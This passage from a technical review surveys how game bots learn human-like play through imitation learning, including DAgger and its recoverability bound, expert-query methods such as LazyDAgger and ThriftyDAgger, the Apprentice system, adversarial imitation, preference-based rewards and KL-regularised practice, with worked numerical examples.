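Keeping the player's action assumes that it would still be right after the change. If a door is 10 degrees to the left and the player turns 10 degrees, moving the door to 12 degrees leaves the recorded turn 2 degrees short. This error is harmless in the open, but it could matter at a doorway or when aiming at a distant enemy. But every action still comes from a person, so small alterations probably reduce realism less than computed recoveries do.

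### Varying the game world

Recordings from more maps help when states are unfamiliar because the world has changed. They may also help with drift, since people who don't know a map take wrong turns and run into dead ends, and the recordings then include those situations.

The robotics study *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared collections of first-person video of people that had the same number of hours but covered different numbers of tasks and places. Its models learned from this video before training on robot tasks. Increasing variety and hours together improved the robots' success more than increasing hours alone. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern for language-model agents that learn from rewards. New environments helped most, new tasks in the same environments helped less, and extra attempts at the same tasks helped least. For one model, the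 fitted exponents for these three were 0.36, 0.23 and 0.09. If the error falls as a power of the amount of data, ten times as many environments would cut it by 56%, and ten times as many attempts would cut it by 19%.

Computer-generated levels can give bots more varied situations to learn from. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained bots on between 100 and 50,000 computer-generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 new ones. The bots learned from rewards rather than recordings. All of them earned points for getting through the level, and two types also earned points for killing enemies or collecting items. A level counted as won if the bot finished it in any of ten attempts. The last column gives the share of moments in recorded human play when the trained bot's preferred action matched the player's.

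| Extra reward | 100 levels | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | Same action as a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 46.2% | 63.0% | 64.8% | 1.6% |
| Killing enemies | 22.2% | 54.0% | 82.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
| Collecting items | 20.2% | 53.5% | 75.1% | 85.5% | 2.1% |

Training on more levels made the bots much more competent, although the enemy-killer eventually got worse, perhaps because the same total practice was spread over more levels. The bots still almost never did what a person would have done. Further training that also rewarded similarity to 50 human recordings for each type of bot raised agreement to between 19% and 39%. Exact agreement is a strict measure, since a jump one moment later may look just as human, but the increase is large enough to show that any resemblance to people came from the recordings rather than the extra levels.

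Imitation learning would require people to play the generated levels. Someone seeing a level for the first time hesitates, looks around and misjudges jumps. A bot trained mainly on recordings of such play could pass for a newcomer, but would look unrealistic on a map that its opponents have played for years.

### What improves with scale

Several studies have measured how imitation bots change with more data and larger networks. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025) studied policies that imitate human play in the team-combat game Bleeding Edge. They found power laws like those for language models, so multiplying the model size or computing budget by a fixed factor has a predictable effect. The numbers in these laws depend heavily on the task, the network and how it encodes the picture, so a studio can't use one game's numbers to plan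 recordings for another. The researchers measured loss, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee better play.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), is more encouraging. It found that loss and average score improved together in Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack as training used more computation. This may still be compatible with the results of Park and Levine, whose policies sometimes succeeded less often after training on larger datasets. A weak policy and a much stronger one will usually differ in both loss and score, but two good policies can have nearly the same loss and handle unfamiliar states very differently.

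The kind of data can also matter more than the amount. Jiang and colleagues trained their smaller model on 190,000 examples from a vision-language model that played from screenshots, and it made 25.1% of the possible progress in unfamiliar games. With 1.37 million examples from programs, it made only 17.3%, and with both sets together 23.4%. On another collection of games, however, the programs' examples were slightly better. The larger model gained more from extra data, rising from 21.2% with 100,000 examples to 28.6% with 1.56 million, while the smaller one rose from 21.2% to 23.4%. Giving more weight to steps that led to progress raised the larger model's score by nearly five points with no extra examples. All of these figures measure how well the models played, not how believable they were.

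Scale also helps with problems other than drift. Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data relied less on misleading cues, and Magne and colleagues found that training on many games helped a bot learn a new one. Neither finding shows that a bot will act sensibly in an unfamiliar state, such as facing a wall.

The usual scaling curve can't show whether more demonstrations solve the problem, because rare states barely affect the average loss. In Minecraft, for example, a single action pours the waterfall, so it has little effect on the average. To find out whether more data helps, a developer should keep a separate test set of staged recoveries, measure the loss on it each time the training data grows, and then start the bot in those positions to see whether it gets out.

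## Does asking an expert about the bot's own states solve it?

Staged recoveries cover the mistakes that a developer thinks of in advance. With expert queries, the bot plays and an expert gives the action to take in the states it reaches. In Boyalakuntla and colleagues' test with equal numbers of labels, choosing states this way raised a robot's success by 21 points. Expert queries often make a bot more competent, but whether they also make it more humanlike depends on who answers, and in many experiments the expert was a program.

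### DAgger, line by line

The standard method is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. Write π* for the expert and π̂ᵢ for the bot's policy in round i. The algorithm is then:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 7 for rounds i = 1, 2, …, N.
3. Form a mixed player πᵢ = βᵢπ* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, which takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ at each decision and the bot's action otherwise.
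4. Let πᵢ play, and record every state it visits.
5. Get the expert's action for each of those states.
6. Add these pairs of states and actions to D, keeping all the old ones.
7. Train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D by behaviour cloning.
8. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. So the expert plays the first round alone, which produces ordinary demonstrations, and the bot plays the later rounds alone. In those rounds the expert still supplies an action for every state, but the game carries out the bot's action.

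Suppose a person walks down the corridor and through the open door ten times, making 300 decisions each time. A bot trained on these 3,000 labels follows the person's route for 120 decisions, then drifts right and catches on the door frame. None of the recordings shows the frame from so close, and the bot keeps walking into it for the remaining 180 decisions. The person then labels the first 120 states of this run "walk forward" and the other 180 "step left", which brings the dataset to 3,300 labels.

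The retrained bot steps left when it reaches the frame, but it has no example of when to stop, so it slides past the opening and catches on the other side. The person labels this run too, with "walk forward" in front of the opening and "step right" beyond it. The next policy, trained on all 3,600 labels, steps left, stops at the opening and walks through.

The second mistake appeared only after the first round of answers had corrected the first one, which is why DAgger needs several rounds. DAgger also keeps the old data, because the latest run contains little except door frames, and a policy trained only on that run might get worse at walking down the corridor.

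### Recoverability and the bound

DAgger's guarantee depends on how much harm one wrong action does. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert play the rest of the match. Recoverability is measured by a number u such that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action and every state the bot can reach. A small u means that the expert can quickly repair any single mistake. For a match of T decisions, Ross and colleagues prove that

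J(bot) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where J is the expected total cost, as before. This ε is the probability that the bot disagrees with the expert in the states that the bot's own play reaches. In the older bound, T²ε, it was the probability of disagreement in the expert's states.

To see where the new bound comes from, imagine a player who lets the bot make the first t decisions and the expert make the rest. With t at zero this is the expert, and with t at T it is the bot. Raising t by one hands a single extra decision to the bot, in a state that the bot has reached by itself. The bot disagrees with the expert there with probability εₜ, and a disagreement costs at most u. Going from the expert to the bot takes T such changes, so

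extra cost ≤ u·Σ εₜ = uTε

An expert might need five decisions to free a bot that catches on a door frame. With T at 300 and ε at 0.1%, a u of 5 limits the extra cost to 1.5. But if the bot steps off a roof and dies, no expert can repair the rest of the match. Then u is close to 300 and the limit is close to 90, which is the older bound. Queries may still help in such a game by making the fatal step rarer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

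A bot can recover quickly from a mistake in the game and still look like a bot to a judge. Suppose it spins on the spot for a quarter of a second before going through a door. The spin barely affects the match, but a judge who saw it may be sure that the player is a bot, and normal play afterwards may not change the judge's mind. If cost measures believability, u can be as large as the length of the rest of the match, even when the character is back on course at once.

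The guarantee for DAgger as a whole has further conditions. With unlimited play in each round, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT, which is 1,500 in the door-frame example, ignoring constant factors. With only a few matches per round, the basic proof requires a number proportional to u²T², which is more than two million. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. And ε can't fall below the error of the best policy the network could learn. If the expert reacts to something the bot can't perceive, more rounds won't remove the resulting error.

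Gao and colleagues point out that these bounds do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data. Later theory showed that querying the expert has no general advantage over behaviour cloning when the amount of data is measured in whole labelled matches. The evidence for using DAgger in games is therefore mainly experimental.

### Karts and platforms

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games in 2011. The first was the racing game Super Tux Kart. They used a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. The bot saw a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels and chose a steering angle five times a second. A person supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels.

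More laps by the person did not reduce the cloned bot's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries. With DAgger, the bot almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. Fifteen laps at five labels a second come to about 50 minutes of steering. A bot trained with an older method, which chose at random between policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues also judged from watching that the DAgger bot drove more smoothly and looked better than the older method's bot, but they did not compare its driving with a person's.

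The second game was Super Mario Bros., where the bot had to choose which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the results of future actions. The expert always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned bot sometimes ended up right beside an obstacle and got stuck there because it had no example to follow. Under DAgger, the bot met these positions during training and eventually learned to get past them.

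After 20 rounds of 5,000 labels, the simplest version of DAgger travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, out of about 4,250. Another version, in which the expert made half of the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on, averaged 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest version collected too many early examples of Mario stuck in one place, while the expert's occasional actions freed him to reach more useful states. The difference is small, but the explanation would also apply to the corridor bot, whose first run produced 180 nearly identical labels at the door frame.

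Both tests used simple models with no hidden layers, so they are mainly of historical interest. They show that expert labels on the states the bot itself reaches can stop it from getting stuck, but not that it will play like a person, particularly in Mario, where the bot was imitating a planner.

### Asking less often

Labelling every state is slow. A ten-minute match at 20 decisions a second has 12,000 states, which would take an expert ten hours to label at three seconds each. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to ask the expert only when the answer is likely to be useful.

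One way to ask an expert is human-gated DAgger, in which a person watches the bot and takes control when it goes wrong. The person's actions during the takeover become new training examples. The person really controls the character, but somebody has to watch all the time, and people react late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a distracted expert as one who waits for a worse situation before stepping in. When a takeover is late, methods that treat only the moments just before it as bad will count some earlier bad moments as acceptable.

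*Easy-IIL* (2026) distinguishes the effort of watching the bot from the effort of operating the controls. The methods below mainly reduce the watching, by having a program decide when to ask the expert.

Such a program needs a signal that something is wrong. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies on the same data and queries the expert when they disagree. In its original form, it also compares the bot's action with the expert's at every step, so a person would have to keep playing throughout. LazyDAgger avoids this by training a separate network to predict when the bot and the expert would differ. The expert takes over when the predicted difference passes a high threshold, and the bot resumes only when it falls below a lower one, so that control doesn't switch back and forth. ThriftyDAgger combines disagreement between policies with an estimate of the chance that the bot will fail to complete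 the task.

Disagreement is a poor signal when several actions are right, as at the fork in the road. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to comparing a bot's actions with a person's in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*. Several of them work at Ubisoft La Forge, a game company's research group, and they set out to build realistic bots without a reward. They propose asking the expert when the state is unfamiliar, whatever action the bot has chosen.

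Their method uses two networks. The first has random settings that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The second learns to reproduce those outputs on the states in the training data. The program then calculates

m(s) = ‖f(s) − g(s)‖²

where f is the fixed network and g the trained one. The error m is small for familiar states, where g has had practice, and usually larger for others. When m passes a threshold, the expert takes over, and keeps control until m has stayed low for a set number of frames. At 20 frames a second, a setting of 40 frames would mean at least two seconds. Without this minimum, the program tended to ask for many very short demonstrations.

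Biré and colleagues tested their method in a racing game, a third-person navigation game and a simulated running task. They report that it needed fewer requests to the expert than earlier methods, and that its final performance was as good or better. Their stated aims were to train effective policies and reduce the expert's work. Realism motivated the project, but they did not set out to measure it.

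Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, measure unfamiliarity more directly, as the distance from a state to its fifth-closest neighbour among the states the expert has labelled. The program asks the expert about a state when this distance exceeds a threshold R. To set R, they let the first cloned policy play, calculate the distance for every state it visits, and choose a percentile of those distances. If R is the 7th percentile, the program asks about roughly 93% of states at first. Each new label makes the surrounding states familiar, so the requests become rarer as training goes on.

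This use of percentiles comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set thresholds from past data. The usual guarantee holds only if new states resemble the old ones, and they don't while the bot is learning. Firouzkouhi and colleagues therefore treat the percentile as a practical control rather than a guarantee of how often the program will query the expert. They also keep R fixed, because recalculating it for each new policy would keep the request rate roughly constant even as the bot improved.

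They compared the number of requests on three simulated control tasks, with trained programs as the experts. The figures are shares of the labels that DAgger used over the same amount of practice:

| Task | EnsembleDAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Firouzkouhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 10.0% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| Pushing an object to a target | 54.2% | 64.5% | 28.3% |
| Hopping on one leg | 86.2% | 27.6% | 36.7% |

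At three seconds a label, labelling 3.4% of the ten-minute match would take about 20 minutes, and labelling 36.7% would take about three hours and 40 minutes. The results vary so much between tasks that a studio couldn't use them to predict its own labelling time. A bot that asks for fewer labels may also learn less. On the pushing task, ThriftyDAgger reached the expert's level in every run that began with 1,000 labelled states, but in only one of the five that began with 20,000.

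Part of the saving comes from no longer asking the expert for labels once the bot is good enough. On the pushing task with 1,000 initial labels, the new method used 65% fewer labels than DAgger over all of training, but only 46% fewer up to the point where the bot matched the expert. Developers who can score their bot could get some of this saving by stopping DAgger early. Believable bots have no such score, so a rule that ends the requests automatically is more useful for them.

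Counting labels also doesn't measure how often the program interrupts the expert. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) counts changes of control instead. Its program calculates in advance the range of states the expert usually passes through at each moment, and hands control to the expert when the bot leaves that range. In a simulated four-legged walking task, control changed hands 187 times before the bot learned the task, compared with 242 for LazyDAgger. The paper's appendix gives very different counts for the same task, 10 for TubeDAgger and 172 for LazyDAgger. TubeDAgger needed fewer switches in both cases, but the size of the saving is uncertain. The method also has to match the bot's current moment to one in the expert's run. That is easy for a regular walk but hard in a shooter, where a player may wait at a corner for three seconds or thirty.

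No single rule for when to ask the expert works best on every task. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses an estimate of the robot's progress to decide when to ask. Its success rate was higher than ThriftyDAgger's on two tasks (40% against 25%, and 90% against 80%) but lower on a third (45% against 50%). *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a network to imitate a person's decisions about when to step in. It reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in how much human takeover was needed and how efficiently the bot learned.

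### When to take over

A person can take over too early or too late, even when the bot does need help. If they take control of the corridor bot ten metres before the door, most of the new recording shows walking that the bot can already do. If they wait until the bot is pressed against the frame, the recording may show how to escape but not the small correction that would have kept the bot off the frame.

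Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, use the expert's first actions to judge the timing. If the expert immediately reverses what the robot was doing, the takeover probably came too late. If the robot would have done the same as the expert, it probably came too early. The program then adjusts the threshold γ for the next attempt:

γ_new = γ·e^(−ky)

Here y is +1 after a late takeover, −1 after an early one and 0 otherwise, and k sets how much the threshold changes. With k at 0.1, a late takeover lowers the threshold by about 10%, so the next request comes sooner. In tests on 11 robot tasks, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives in most comparisons with equal numbers of expert actions.

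The test for an early takeover can fail on normal human play. If the bot goes left at a fork and the person goes right, both may be behaving normally, but because their actions differ, the program would not postpone the next takeover. A person who likes to step back and look around before moving on could also appear to be correcting a late takeover every time.

Fast games make timing harder still. Kobayashi (2026) argues in *CubeDAgger* that a brief delay at the handover between robot and person is usually harmless when the robot handles still objects, but can ruin a task that involves quick movement. An abrupt change from the robot's action to the person's can also make the robot lose its balance. Kobayashi's system therefore blends the person's action with those of several policies instead of switching between them. After 30 minutes of this kind of interaction, a four-legged robot learned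 to scoop up balls with a net.

In a game, blending would prevent sudden camera jerks, and the dataset would still store the person's own inputs. But if the mouse only partly controlled the camera, the person could overcorrect, as people can when their controls are disturbed.

### Apprentice

The most detailed recent test in games is Apprentice, Zhou and colleagues' system whose cloned agent fell onto the spikes in NS-Shaft. It plays nine browser games from screenshots, using a keyboard and mouse. The game pauses every 50 milliseconds of game time while it decides what to do.

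Its experts are programs, one for each game, that read positions and speeds from the game's internal state. The expert for Chrome Dino, in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti, calculates the period in which a jump would clear the next cactus and presses the key in the middle of it. The expert for Cubefield, in which the player steers a ship between cubes, searches 1.2 seconds ahead at every decision. The developers revised each program after its failures until it succeeded in at least half of its attempts at every task. The finished experts succeeded in 93.0% of all attempts, compared with 16.0% for a large vision-language model playing from screenshots.

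Zhou and colleagues first trained a smaller vision-language model on 1,125 successful recordings of these experts, about 600,000 steps. They then let the trained agent play and had the expert label every state it reached. They used these labels in two kinds of training. In the first, the agent learned to imitate the expert's action. In the second, it drew several possible actions for each state and received a reward of 1 for each that matched the expert's, 0 for each that didn't, and −0.5 for each that the game did not allow.

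Both gave extra weight to states where mistakes are hard to repair. To find them, the researchers ran a simulation in which the agent did the opposite of what the expert advised for n steps, after which the expert took over. The largest n that the character could survive is the state's slack, σ, and the state's weight is

κ = 1 + b/(1 + σ)

where b controls the strength of the effect. With b at 1, a state with no slack has a weight of 2, and one that allows nine wrong steps has a weight of 1.1. This is close to a direct measurement of recoverability, although it counts only survival.

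These were the success rates, overall and in two of the games:

| Training after the offline stage | All nine games | NS-Shaft | Chrome Dino |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| Imitation on the agent's own states | 28.1% | 65.0% | 0.0% |
| Reward for matching the expert | 39.4% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| Both, without the extra weights | 40.6% | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| Both, with the extra weights | 57.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

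Only the complete method did better than offline imitation. Each overall figure comes from 360 attempts, with a margin of error of about five points, so 39.4% and 40.6% may be no worse than 43.3%. But imitation on the agent's own states clearly made it worse, contrary to what DAgger's results would suggest.

The most likely reason is that this part of Apprentice updates the agent on each short stretch of play and then moves on, whereas DAgger keeps every earlier label and trains on all of them. The fall from 65% to zero in Chrome Dino looks like the result of the agent forgetting what it had learned. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they also warn that strictly copying an expert who never varies can make an agent's choices too uniform. Testing a version that kept the old recordings in the training data would help show whether forgetting caused the fall.

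In NS-Shaft, the complete method corrected the failure on the conveyor. The new agent released the right key as it fell, held the left one, and landed on a ledge a quarter of a second later. This correction doesn't show whether the original fault was unfamiliarity or a bias towards waiting, because the new training again gave more weight to the moments around each action and could have fixed either.

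The gains were uneven across the other games. Success in Pac-Man rose from 35% to 77.5%, but in Cubefield it fell from 95% to 82.5%. In Temple Run 2, average progress toward the goal rose from 50% to 93%, but the agent completed the tasks slightly less often.

All of these figures measure competence. Zhou and colleagues list limited variety as a weakness, because the agent learns from experts whose behaviour doesn't vary. A person playing Chrome Dino jumps early or late and sometimes panics, while Apprentice learns from a program that always aims for the middle of the safe period. The agent also sees only one previous step, from 50 milliseconds earlier. That may be enough to tell which way a cactus is moving, but not how long a player has been guarding a corner.

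### Who can answer for a human player?

The obvious expert for a believable bot is a person, but DAgger requires that person to choose actions for states the bot reached, which players don't normally do. A player shown a single picture of a wall can't tell whether the character was chasing somebody or running away. With three seconds to think, the player will also tend to choose a sensible action, when in a match they might have hesitated or turned too far. Training on such answers could make the bot more competent but less human.

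An expert who answers in real time must react as quickly as in normal play, but without full control. Biré and colleagues point out that a player steering a car partly driven by a policy must keep adapting to the policy's actions, which is disorienting and unlike normal play. Wang and Kantor describe a similar problem in robotics, where constant switching between the expert's actions and the policy's makes the robot oscillate, and the expert struggles to correct it.

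Takeovers are the best reply to this objection because the person plays with working controls, so the recorded recovery has human timing, including any overshoot. As with staged recoveries, the person should first see the bot's last few seconds of play. Deleting the person's confused first moments instead would also remove the moments closest to the bot's mistake. Wang and Kantor note that long takeovers can carry the character far from the states the bot would have reached.

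The people whose play trained the bot may not be available to correct it. The professionals in Durst and colleagues' Counter-Strike recordings are unlikely to do so, and the thousands of people whose videos trained NitroGen would be hard to reach. A studio can hire other players instead, which is good enough for many purposes because the bot only has to pass for a human player, not a particular one. But if it plays like a professional until it gets stuck against a wall and then plays like a tester, an opponent may notice the change.

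Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the expert's approach changes between the recordings and the queries in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*. In their example, a robot learned to wipe a line off a surface with a straight stroke, and the expert later switched to a zigzag. Their program keeps a range around each action it predicts. The range widens when the expert's answer falls outside it and narrows slightly when the answer falls inside. The program asks more often when the range is wide, so the robot asked more after the change and quickly learned the zigzag.

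If the recordings come from a cautious player and the answers from an aggressive one, the program would treat the difference in style as a sign that the bot needs more help. The bot would gradually take on the aggressive player's style. A robot's owner would want the robot to adapt to their answers in this way, but for a game bot it could be a fault.

A developer could reduce this problem by using the extra input c described earlier to mark which player each label came from, then setting c to the original player during matches. The policy would have to learn from the second player how to get away from a wall, and from the original player how to move while doing it. It is an open question whether a network can combine the two. It might work for habits that show up everywhere, such as how fast a player turns the camera. It would be less likely to work for those that appear only in trouble,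 such as firing wildly when cornered, because the original player's recordings contain few examples of them.

Using a program as the expert avoids the fatigue, delay and limited availability of human experts. *MimicBot* (2021), a bot for a fantasy football game, learned from scripted agents, and its developers presented this as a way to get stronger play without collecting human games. This is a sensible choice for a competition, but a bot meant to be believable would learn to play like a script instead of a person.

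A program that reads the game's internal state also has information the bot lacks. In the original corridor example, it would detect that the enemy behind the closed door was reloading and recommend rushing in. The bot can't see the enemy, so it would learn either to rush closed doors in general or to rely on some accidental cue. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, found evidence of this problem in a very different task, assigning patients to doctors. Policies trained on experts that planned for an uncertain future were better than policies trained on experts that had been given the future in advance. Querying during training helped mainly with the experts that had this advance information, since learning once from recordings already worked well with the others.

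A developer could limit the program to what the bot perceives and add a human reaction time. But a program that also chose actions as a human would is already a believable bot, so the developer wouldn't need to train another. A second network trained on the same recordings can't serve as the expert either, because it would have no more examples of the wall to learn from. Scripted answers make most sense for short, simple recoveries, where a few rules may describe human behaviour well enough. Even there, Liu and colleagues' recovery program for Counter-Strike turned the view in equal steps, which a person wouldn't do.

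The most promising way to get human-like play is probably to have a program find unfamiliar states in the bot's latest matches, then have people play from a few seconds before each one until they are back on a normal route. The developer adds these recordings to all the earlier ones, retrains the bot and repeats the process. With 40 states per round and 15 seconds of play for each, a round would take ten minutes of human play.

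The experiments described here did not test whether asking an expert makes a bot more believable. Ross and colleagues counted falls and distance, Firouzkouhi and colleagues counted labels and reward, and Zhou and colleagues counted completed tasks. A test of believability would have judges watch clips that begin just before a recovery, some played by the bot and some by people starting from the same positions. If the bot gets away from the wall every time but the judges can always pick it out, the queries have only made it more competent.

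## What can be done without more recordings or an expert?

A bot can practise for as long as its developer likes and reach many unfamiliar states, but practice alone doesn't show which actions are right there. Apprentice learned the right actions from a reward for matching its expert. Without an expert, the developer needs another signal, such as a network that distinguishes bots from people, a preference between two clips, a score for winning, or a measured distance from the recordings. Each signal is only a partial substitute for a description of human play, so a bot may exploit it, as it would a hand-written reward, or lose human habits along with its mistakes.

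### Practising against a discriminator

Adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trains two networks against each other. One is the bot's policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s,a) that they came from a person's recording and not from the bot's play. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the training as a loop of three steps: the bot plays, the discriminator trains on the new play and the recordings, and reinforcement learning makes the policy better at fooling the discriminator. The objective is

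min over π, max over D:  E_human[log D(s,a)] + E_bot[log(1 − D(s,a))]

where E_human is an average over the recordings and E_bot an average over the bot's own play. A common choice for the bot's reward is

r = −log(1 − D(s,a))

Behaviour cloning never examines the states that the bot's own actions lead to, but the discriminator does, so drifting lowers the reward directly. Suppose that walking forward into a nearby wall makes up one in 100,000 human decisions and one in 100 of the bot's. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of both, its best estimate is

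D = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.001

and the bot's reward is about 0.001. A decision that the bot and people make equally often has a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. Each decision spent walking into the wall therefore costs the bot almost 0.69, and training favours whatever returns it to familiar ground soonest.

The bot's turn away from a wall could look human or mechanical. If the recordings contain no examples of people turning away from walls, the discriminator has nothing to compare the bot's turn with, so the bot can learn to leave an unfamiliar state without learning how a person would leave it.

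Sometimes a bot should stay in an unfamiliar state. Ho and Ermon point out that a finite set of recordings omits most of what the expert might do, so matching it exactly would forbid the missing states and actions merely for lack of data. They therefore use a softer penalty. Even so, if an opponent forces the bot onto a roof that no recorded player climbed, the discriminator may rate every action there as equally inhuman. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises adversarial methods because they can force a bot to follow the teacher's path where it doesn't suit the current state.

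The reward formula also affects how the bot plays, in ways that don't come from the recorded players. Because −log(1 − D) is never negative, a bot can collect more of it by staying alive longer, perhaps by hiding. With log D, every reward is negative, so the bot may gain by dying early.

The discriminator can also tell people from bots by an irrelevant difference. Żołna, Reed and colleagues found in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) that discriminators tend to pick up accidental visual differences, which makes their reward a poor measure of how well the task is done. Pixels2Play's early recordings would have carried this risk because they contained video compression that the live game lacked. A discriminator could have recognised every recording by its compression and given the bot almost no reward, however human its play. Żołna and colleagues restricted what the discriminator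 could learn, and their robots then did better than with cloning or ordinary adversarial imitation. They measured the robots' success at handling objects, not whether the movements looked human.

### Preferences between clips

Comparing two clips is easier than writing a reward, and a network can learn a reward from the comparisons. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested the whole process in the team-combat game Bleeding Edge. At the start of a match, players run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads, which launch them towards different parts of the map. The researchers wanted a bot that always took the same jumppad.

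The researchers first trained a bot to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. The bot reached a jumppad in only 56% of attempts, probably in part because the tests differed from the recordings. For example, each test began with no previous frames in the bot's memory. They then trained it further to imitate 300 successful runs selected from their existing recordings, which raised the success rate to 89%.

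The bot then made 2,400 runs, and a program ranked them. A run to the preferred jumppad beat a run to another one, which beat a failure, and within each group the shorter run won. A reward model learned to give each run a score R such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The model has the same form as the Elo formula for chess. If A scores two points more than B, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. After training on only about 100 comparisons, the model agreed with the ranking program on over 90% of new pairs. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

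Finally, the bot practised for 9,600 runs, about a day of play, with the model's score as its reward. It learned to take the left jumppad consistently, but when the researchers chose the right one instead, its success rate reached only about 40%. The bot started half of its runs on the right side of the island, but only 1% of the runs that had reached the right jumppad began there, so practice from that side gave it almost no successes to learn from. The researchers fixed this by training the bot to imitate the top-scoring fifth of its own runs before it practised.

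The same difficulty would affect a bot that never turns away from a wall, because a reward model, however good, can only raise the probability of something the bot sometimes does. It is also unreliable in places the comparisons didn't cover. In the robotics study *FDPP* (2025), a reward model trained on 1,024 comparisons gave values near zero outside the area those comparisons covered. A developer who wants better recoveries should therefore include clips of the bot in trouble among the comparisons.

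Jelley and colleagues made their bot more competent at a chosen task, but they may also have made it less humanlike. The cloned bot sometimes took indirect routes, as people do. The ranking favoured short runs, which discouraged looking around or hesitating. No judges assessed how humanlike the bot's behaviour was, and the study used no human preferences.

Real preferences can capture more of what a designer wants, but they have not yet been an easy substitute. In the 2022 Minecraft contest, Milani and colleagues allowed at most ten hours of human feedback in the final training. Like KAIROS, the team KABasalt built its method around preferences and scored slightly below the cloning baseline. But KABasalt's main contribution was getting existing learning software to work with the VPT network, so its result was as much a test of that engineering as of learning from preferences.

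AI models can now make the comparisons instead. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), one model describes pairs of racing clips side by side, and another uses the descriptions to choose which driver did more to achieve a stated goal, with no ties allowed. A developer would only need to change the prompt to ask which driver looked more human, but would have to check the answers against those of human judges, as with any learned judge of believability.

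### Practising for a score while staying close to people

A developer who has a score for the task, such as winning, can let the bot practise on it and charge the bot for departing from human play. If τ is the cloned policy, the bot maximises

average reward − λ·KL(π‖τ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the bot's probabilities are from the clone's:

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a|s)·log(π(a|s)/τ(a|s))

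It is zero when the two policies are identical. λ sets how heavily the bot is penalized for departing from the clone, so a large λ keeps the bot close to the clone and a small one lets it pursue the reward.

For a single choice, the best policy has a simple form. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one:

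r(a) − λ·(log(π(a)/τ(a)) + 1) + constant = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·e^(r(a)/λ)

The bot starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

Return to the fork where 70% of players go left and 30% go right, and suppose that going left wins 40% of rounds and going right wins 60%. With λ at 1, the odds of going right are

(0.3/0.7) × e^((0.6 − 0.4)/1) = 0.43 × 1.22 = 0.52

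which is a probability of 34%. With λ at 0.05, the exponential factor is e^4, or about 55, and the probability rises to 96%. The first bot still divides its choices much as people do, but wins only 47% of rounds, compared with 46% for the clone. The second wins 59% and has almost stopped going left.

The same λ also applies in unfamiliar states, where the clone may be wrong. Suppose the clone faces a wall and gives turning away a probability of only 0.1%. Suppose also that this one choice decides the round, and that the bot wins half the time if it turns away and never if it keeps walking into the wall.

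| | Clone | λ = 1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right at the fork | 30% | 34% | 96% |
| Turns away from the wall | 0.1% | 0.16% | 96% |

The larger λ preserves the human choice at the fork and the clone's mistake at the wall, while the smaller λ corrects both. A developer could make λ smaller in unfamiliar states, where the clone is a poor guide to human play, but would need a way to detect those states and a threshold for calling them unfamiliar. Even with a good threshold, the reward would favour the most useful escape over the most human one.

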